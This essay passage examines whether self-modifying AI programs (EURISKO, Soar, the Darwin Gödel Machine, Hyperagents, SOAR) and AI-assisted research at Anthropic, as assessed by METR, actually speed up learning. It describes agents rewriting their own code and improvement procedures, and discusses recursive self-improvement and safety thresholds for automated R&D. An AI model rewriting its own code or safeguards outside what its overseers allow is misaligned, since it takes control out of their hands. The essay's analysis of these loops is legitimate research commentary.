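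A different experiment came closer to a frozen-improver control. EURISKO simulated animals that competed and reproduced, and it learned rules about which changes go well together, such as thicker fur with a thicker layer of fat. The animals hardly improved with random mutations but improved quickly when the learned rules guided the mutations. This is evidence that the program had become better at producing improvements, but Lenat gives no numbers, and he tested the rules in the same simulation they came from.

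EURISKO did less well in other fields. In mathematics, 500 hours of work produced about 1,000 new concepts, of which 200 were interesting. Eleven of those were valuable heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. EURISKO also played Go, but never very well. It adapted general strategies, such as the feint and the trap, that Lenat had taken from chess and bridge and entered himself.

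Lenat's program did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where it found a compact device that computes two logical functions at once. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as long as the search for fleet designs. Lenat concluded that such programs work best in fields that people have hardly explored. A test of learning speed set in a newly invented field could therefore overrate a program that merely searches through many candidates.

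### Soar and its chunks

Soar, which John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell began developing in the 1980s, learns in a simpler way. It solves problems by applying rules. When its rules do not determine what to do next, it sets up a subgoal and searches for an answer. Through a process called chunking, it then saves the answer as the action of a new rule, or *chunk*, whose conditions are the facts the answer depended on. The next time those facts hold, Soar applies the chunk and skips the search.

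Suppose Soar works out in a game of noughts and crosses that it must block an opponent who has two marks in a row. The answer depends only on that row, so the chunk leaves out the other squares and applies in many positions Soar has never encountered.

Chunking can store more than single moves. In earlier work it had produced rules for choosing between options and rules for carrying out steps. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird and colleagues added *macro-operators*, sequences of steps that the system can run as one. In experiments on a sliding-tile puzzle, noughts and crosses, and part of a program for configuring computers, Soar improved with practice, and its chunks also helped in problems other than those that produced them.

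Chunks transfer between these problems because the problems share situations. A chunk is a stored result in a general form that applies only when its conditions hold, so few chunks would apply to a task that had nothing in common with earlier ones. The chunking mechanism itself never changes, so Soar turns an answer into a rule the same way after 1,000 chunks as after one. It accumulates knowledge but doesn't get a better way of learning. In this respect it is like Sunehag's program that keeps its last answer, though more sophisticated.

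Storing chunks also adds work. Soar has to check its rules against its memory at every step, and some chunks take a great deal of computation to check. If a chunk has four conditions and ten facts could satisfy each, there may be 10,000 combinations to consider. If the search that the chunk replaced took 50 steps of 100 comparisons each, or 5,000 in all, checking the chunk once takes twice as much work as the search. Soar also has to check the chunk when it turns out not to apply.

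In *A Transformational Analysis of Expensive Chunks*, Kim and Rosenbloom use the term *utility problem* for the fact that a system can take longer to run after learning than before it. They follow the steps that turn a solved problem into a rule to find where the extra time comes from. Another approach is to restrict the kinds of condition that a rule may contain. This limits the computation needed to check each rule, but the rules can express less, so the system may need more of them.

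After practice, Soar may need far fewer steps to solve a problem but take more time than before. A test of learning speed that counted only steps would then show an improvement even though Soar had become slower.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Lenat judged his program's changes by experience, but the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter standard in his theory of *Gödel machines*. Under this standard, a program may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the change will increase its expected success. *Goedel Machines* contains a theorem that such rewrites are optimal overall, apart from the limits Kurt Gödel discovered on what can be proved. The proofs are hard to find. Proving that a new editing tool will help a coding program, for example, would require a formal description of every bug the program will ever have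 to fix.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. It starts from one simple coding agent, a program in which a language model writes and edits code. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which proposes a framework for evolving agent harnesses and reviews earlier systems in an appendix, this first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The loop then works like this:

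1. It selects a parent from an archive of agents.
2. The parent edits its own code to produce a new agent.
3. The loop tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive and can become a parent. Otherwise the loop discards it.

An archive preserves changes that look unpromising now but may lead to good ones later. A loop that kept only the current best agent would discard such changes.

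An agent can change its tools and its way of working, but not the language model or the rules for keeping the archive and selecting parents. Like Lenat's protected core, those rules are out of the agents' reach, but here it is because the developers left changing them for future work. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, regard such fixed, human-designed loops as the main weakness of self-improving agents. They argue that an agent should judge its own abilities, decide what to learn next and evaluate how well it learned.

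The agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from public software projects, and from 14 to 31 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The language model never changed, so these gains came from the code around it. Part of the rise is expected because the first agent was so basic, and selecting agents by their scores also inflates those scores somewhat.

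The developers ran a frozen-improver control, a version of the loop in which the original agent made all the changes, however good its descendants became. That version did significantly worse than the full loop, so letting the improver change helped. The improved agents also did better with other language models, on the other benchmark, and in programming languages the loop had not trained on.

All of this is programming, though, and the measure is the share of problems solved. Nobody counted how many attempts each successive agent needed to learn an unfamiliar kind of task. Better tools for reading and editing files would help an agent with almost any programming problem, but would not help it learn a new game or a new science.

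### Whether a good agent has good descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that programs better should also be better at improving agents, since changing an agent's code is itself a programming task. *Hyperagents* states this assumption explicitly. The Self-Improving Coding Agent depends on it even more directly, because it chooses the agent with the best benchmark score to make the next change.

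The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), by Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues, tests this assumption. Its developers found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants do, and they call this the mismatch between performance and "metaproductivity". They therefore judge an agent by its *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. In an invented example, a loop has to choose between two parents:

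| Agent | Own score | Scores of its descendants | Average of descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 39%, 40%, 41% | 40% |
| B | 34% | 45%, 48%, 51% | 48% |

A loop that selects by score picks A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would pick B, because B's line has improved much more. A loop has tested only a few descendants of each agent, so it has to estimate how good a line is from the results so far. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* summarizes the theoretical argument for selecting by line. Under reasonable assumptions, a program with access to the true value of every line could, without any proofs, do what a Gödel machine does.

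On SWE-bench and Polyglot, this way of selecting parents produced better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, using less computation. The gains carried over to other sets of programming problems and other language models. These experiments compared search methods, which is a different test from freezing the improver.

If an agent's score does not predict how much its descendants will gain, a rising score is weak evidence that a loop has become better at improving itself. The mismatch therefore supports the first premise of the argument for learning speed, and it comes from programming, where skill at the task and skill at self-modification should be most closely related. However, clade scores are still averages of skill, so they would not distinguish a line that reached 48 per cent after ten modifications from one that reached it after 200.

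### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at modifying itself. This assumption is much weaker outside programming, because getting better at grading mathematics doesn't teach an agent to edit code. *Hyperagents* addresses this by letting the meta agent rewrite itself as well as the task agent.

Some of the program's changes to itself were general methods for running a search, such as a memory that lasts from one version to the next and a way of tracking how well earlier versions had performed. These changes are better evidence than a higher score that the program got better at making improvements, because they aren't specific to any task.

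The controls suggest that these changes mattered. When the developers ran the loop on reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for simulated robots, it did better than a version whose meta agent could not change. They reserved grading Olympiad-level mathematics for the transfer test, in which they froze the meta agent and allowed a fixed number of modifications. Only a program that had already been through the loop improved substantially.

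This experiment is the closest of those on these programs to a test of learning speed, because it fixed the number of modifications, and therefore the amount of experience, and the loop had not practised on mathematics. But the experiment transferred the task agent along with the meta agent, and reviewing a paper resembles grading a proof, since both involve judging reasoning against a standard. Some of the gain could therefore come from what the task agent had already learned about judging. A swap test in a field less similar to reviewing would be stronger evidence.

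Gödel Agent, an earlier system than Hyperagents, can also change its own improvement procedure, because it rewrites its code in memory while it runs. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), both programs have made gains in more than one field. MetaRSI's swap test provides cleaner evidence than either program that an improver got better, but it too measured skill rather than learning speed.

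### SOAR

SOAR, a 2025 system unrelated to Soar, solves ARC puzzles by writing Python programs. Unlike the Gödel-style programs, it also changes the language model itself. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes two alternating phases. In the search phase, the model writes candidate programs for a puzzle and refines the promising ones. In the learning phase, the developers' software fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on the record of its search.

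Most candidate programs are wrong, but SOAR can still learn from them through *hindsight learning*. Suppose a puzzle requires rotating a grid, and the model writes a program that mirrors it instead. That program correctly solves a different puzzle, whose outputs are the mirrored grids. SOAR saves the inputs, the mirrored outputs and the program as a solved puzzle. Every failed program that runs can become a training example in this way, even if nobody knows the answer to the original puzzle.

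SOAR solved 52 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. GPT-4.1 solved 8 per cent and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 20.75 per cent, but these larger commercial models did not have SOAR's long search. To measure what the fine-tuning adds, one has to compare the fine-tuned model with the original model given the same search.

The fine-tuning makes the model more efficient at writing and refining programs, so later versions should need fewer candidates to solve a puzzle, which is close to the criterion of fewer attempts per generation. But the model trains on thousands of grid transformations, many of them variations on the puzzles it has to solve, and the test puzzles belong to the same family. It may have become a better learner, or it may only know more about grids. As with the invented Loop 3, only testing it on a new family of tasks could show which.

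A frozen-improver control is hard to define here. The search method and training recipe never change, so in one sense the improver is already frozen, but the model writes the programs its successor trains on. A control could have the original model write all the training programs. If later versions then improved more slowly, that would suggest that better models write better training programs for their successors.

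### The answers compared

In this table, "not measured" means that the developers reported no such result, and "does not apply" means that the improver cannot change.

| Program | What it could change | Learning speed on unfamiliar tasks | Frozen-improver control | Gains in other task families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Its concepts | Not measured | Does not apply | Not measured |
| EURISKO | Concepts, heuristics and slots | Not measured | Informal: random against guided mutation, without numbers | Heuristics survived a change of rules in one game |
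| Soar | Its rules, by adding chunks | Not measured | Does not apply | Yes, between problems that share situations |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Not measured | Yes, and it did worse than the full loop | Other programming languages and benchmarks only |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Not measured | Not measured; compared with other loops | Other programming benchmarks only |
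| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the improvement procedure | Partly: gain at grading mathematics per fixed number of modifications | Yes, and it did worse than the full loop | Yes, though the task agent moved too |
| SOAR | The language model's weights | Not measured outside grid puzzles | Does not apply to the training recipe | Not measured |

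## AI-assisted AI research, judged by learning speed

Most of the self-modifying programs changed the code around a language model but not the model itself. A laboratory that uses its models to build the next ones is a large loop that replaces the whole model each time. Its improver includes the researchers, their AI agents and the chips they run experiments on.

In principle, a laboratory could run a frozen-improver control. Two teams would start from the same model with the same number of chips, but one would use the newest agents and the other only agents from a year earlier. If the first team's new model learned unfamiliar tasks from fewer attempts than the second team's, the newer agents would be the cause. But the laboratory would have to give half its chips to a team it had deliberately slowed down, and no laboratory is known to have done this. Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI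 research therefore rest on less direct evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, figures on how efficiently Anthropic uses computing and data, counts of code, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

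For its central measurement, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

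The estimate depends partly on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that view.

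The estimate also depends on other choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year since, the acceleration is 1.9, but it falls to 1.4 if the true earlier rate was 13.5 points.

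METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without its help the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by helping people and much less by working autonomously, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

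Readers can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Its researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, some of which had several plausible readings. The 80 per cent figure is an expert opinion based on largely secret evidence, whereas the 1.9 figure is a calculation with a published method and interval.

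Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap and so increase the risks that worry METR. This safety argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company about to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should demand the full report.

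### Why a faster rate is not faster learning

The index measures how much skill Anthropic's models gain per year, and a laboratory can double that without its models learning any more from the same experience. In this invented example, two laboratories speed up equally, and neither uses more computing for training than before:

| | Before | Laboratory X | Laboratory Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice attempts per year | 10 million | 19 million | 10 million |
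| Index points per million attempts | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Index points gained per year | 10 | 19 | 19 |

At laboratory X, AI agents rewrote the training software so that the same chips run nearly twice as many attempts. Its models get more practice but learn no more from each attempt. At laboratory Y, agents found a training method that lets its models learn nearly twice as much from each attempt. Both laboratories would score 1.9 in METR's analysis, although only Y's models learn more efficiently. The example assumes that progress is proportional to practice, which is unrealistic, but the same problem arises without that assumption.

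METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Laboratory X's method, which gets more practice out of the same compute, could still have contributed to it. A company could also have its agents write better practice problems, so that the model gains more from each attempt but learns in the same way.

Anthropic probably knows which laboratory it resembles more. It gave METR historical records on data efficiency, among other subjects, and a figure for how much practice successive models needed to reach the same skill would largely answer the question. But none of the main findings METR lists concerns data efficiency.

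The index's tasks are also the wrong kind for measuring learning speed. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain that METR's "well-specified" tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade, as opposed to "messy" ones that are harder to define. Developers can prepare for well-specified tasks because an automatic grader lets a model practise on millions of similar ones. METR says it may be overestimating the acceleration because it focuses on checkable tasks, but may also be underestimating it because the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

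*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on public models from 20 November, concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are rising quickly and that even these skills are getting harder to measure.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic published its own estimates in the months around METR's investigation. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month the company said that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic said its own models had made these ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude would lead most of the company's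 research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The share of work that Claude leads can rise because the models have become more skilled, because staff have learned to trust them with more, or because the company is doing more of the work that suits them. A model that needs as much experience as its predecessor to learn something new could still lead far more projects if its training covered what those projects require.

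The company's estimates of its overall acceleration also rose during the autumn. By Mowshowitz's account, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, about six weeks before METR's report. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's own estimate was 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 may therefore reflect a faster pace or only more complete data.

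Employees' estimates are far higher. According to The Indian Express, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. For example, a hypothetical 100-day project might have 55 days of work that AI can make 12 times faster and 45 days of waiting for experiments to run. AI would cut the 55 days to about 5, so the project would take about 50 days and be only twice as fast.

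METR (2026) had already criticized this kind of evidence in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited earlier research in which people had trouble answering such questions accurately.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several standard economic models to work out what this implies for productivity. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and he notes that colleagues disagree with his conclusion and that nobody else has checked the mathematics.

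A simple version of such a model shows how much depends on that assumption. If research output depends equally on code and on everything else, and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code raises output by the square root of 8, or 2.8 times. If half the new lines are padding, useful code has risen only fourfold and output has doubled. If code accounts for a third of output instead of half, output doubles even without padding. *My picture of the present in AI*, another outside estimate from the spring, gave a lower speed-up for research engineering, 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later.

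McCandlish's statement was more cautious than the polls. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, that AI is speeding up the company's research, and that it is hard to say by how much. He described METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This fits the timeline in Anthropic's June publication *When AI builds itself*, which gives the date "20XX?" for the stage at which agents build and train models themselves. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

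The speed of progress matters for safety rules whether or not the models learn more efficiently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, reading the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy to mean that the company has already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

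### Diminishing returns and Naam's estimate

Sceptics can accept that AI has sped up research and still argue that the effect will not build on itself. The main reason to expect this, which METR acknowledges, is that research ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing amounts of computing, so speeding up a laboratory as a whole would take an extraordinary increase in other inputs.

If each doubling of research labour speeds up progress by 30 per cent, for example, a company needs about six times the labour to go twice as fast and about 39 times the labour to go four times as fast. Many AI agents can supply the first sixfold increase, but doubling the speed again requires another sixfold increase. If research works roughly this way, AI could be contributing enormously to a doubled pace, and the loop could still level off soon.

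Naam's estimate that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself concerns this second issue. Feedback sustains itself if each improvement speeds up research by at least enough to offset the extra work the next one needs. If the next improvement takes 30 per cent more work and the new model makes research only 5 per cent faster, the feedback is six times too weak. Progress is still faster than it would be without AI, but each step takes longer than the last unless the company adds people or chips. Naam also read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in 2026.

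METR's figure is an average over a year, so it doesn't refute him. Anthropic's rate could have jumped to 1.9 in October 2025 and stayed there, like Cleo's learning speed after her one lesson from the tutor. Or it could have risen steadily from 1.0 to 2.8, which also averages 1.9 and would mean that the improvements were building on one another. The confidence interval is too wide to tell these apart. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased again, which favours the second possibility, but it gives this only as a reason its estimate may be too low.

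Forecasts made before the report count somewhat against the sceptics. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind several times as it saw more detail and isn't confident in the conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

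### Evidence on learning speed

Data, one of those possible bottlenecks, bears directly on learning efficiency. METR's finding that data should not run short within a year is weak evidence about whether the loop could move on to work with slow or expensive feedback, because the index covers tasks that a program or a model can grade, where practice is usually cheap. The finding therefore does little to contradict the argument of Patel and Transformer that progress will slow wherever practice is expensive.

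To measure learning efficiency in training, a laboratory could train several generations of models on a skill new to all of them, such as programming in a newly invented language, and compare how much practice each needed. Companies publish scores for their new models but rarely how much practice produced them, so nobody outside can make this comparison. The best public substitute is Patel and Han's study of pre-training, which suggests that the gains came more from training data than from learning methods. The study doesn't cover methods that companies keep secret.

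We have better evidence about learning during use, when the model's weights are fixed and it must learn from its context or notes. In Singh and colleagues' board-game experiments, Claude Opus 5 gained nearly 17 times as many points per dollar spent on learning as Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model from the same company. Opus 5 also did far better than Opus 4.8 on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which count actions rather than dollars. The newer model therefore learned faster in use on two measures with different weaknesses.

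The size of the gain is much less certain, because differences in price, chess-related training data and ARC Prize's instructions could each account for part of it.

These results support the view that learning during use improved while AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, but they don't show that the two are connected. METR's acceleration is in the pace of benchmark gains, and one cannot credit 80 per cent of the improvement in learning speed to AI.

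### Research questions without a published answer

AI research itself can serve as the unfamiliar task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two papers that human researchers had not yet published, so the answers could not have been in the agents' training data. The original authors, who knew the problems well, then judged the results.

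Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the authors rejected their results on both questions. A second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two questions are too few to establish how often agents fail at such work, and both companies have since released stronger models. But the outcome fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI mostly helps people do research and rarely completes it alone.

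An agent can waste much of its experience by failing to notice a dead end, as in the experiment that Salvaggio cites. Suppose a researcher thinks a new training method is equally likely to work or not, and an experiment succeeds 60 per cent of the time if the method works and 30 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Each failed experiment multiplies the odds that the method works by 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. After six failures in a row, the probability that it works is below 4 per cent, and an efficient learner would drop it. An agent that goes on for 40 experiments has wasted 34 of them, however good its code is.

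Researchers would need more questions and several generations of models to turn this kind of study into a test of learning speed. They could give each model the same unpublished questions and count the experiments it runs before the original authors accept its conclusion. Questions that a model never answers would have to count as using the full budget, as in the earlier example with easy and hard tasks. The test would be expensive, because experts have to judge every result and each question can be used only until its answer is public. But it would measure the ability that the argument for a self-improving loop depends on, in AI research, where the loop would have to use it.

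### AI, people and compute

The public also cannot tell what caused GPT-6 Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable about how much AI agents, staff and additional computing each contributed to Astra's design.

AI capabilities can accelerate sharply without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Those models date from 2024, when AI agents could do little research on their own, so people must have come up with most of the idea behind them. If people have had an equally important idea since, benchmark scores would rise faster in much the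 same way as if AI agents had come up with it.

Revenue growth is another possible cause. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026, and points out that more revenue pays for more compute. METR's finding about Anthropic excludes only training compute. Companies also use compute for experiments and for running the agents, and METR's published finding doesn't show how much those contributed.

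It may not be possible to divide the credit cleanly, because the causes depend on one another. Suppose a laboratory's staff would make 10 points of progress a year on their own, and 19 with agents that need a new data centre to run. Removing either the agents or the data centre would lose the same 9 points, so each seems to deserve all the credit for the acceleration. METR's 80 per cent refers to how much slower Anthropic would be without AI. A similar question about chips or particular researchers could also have a high answer, so the shares need not add up to 100 per cent.
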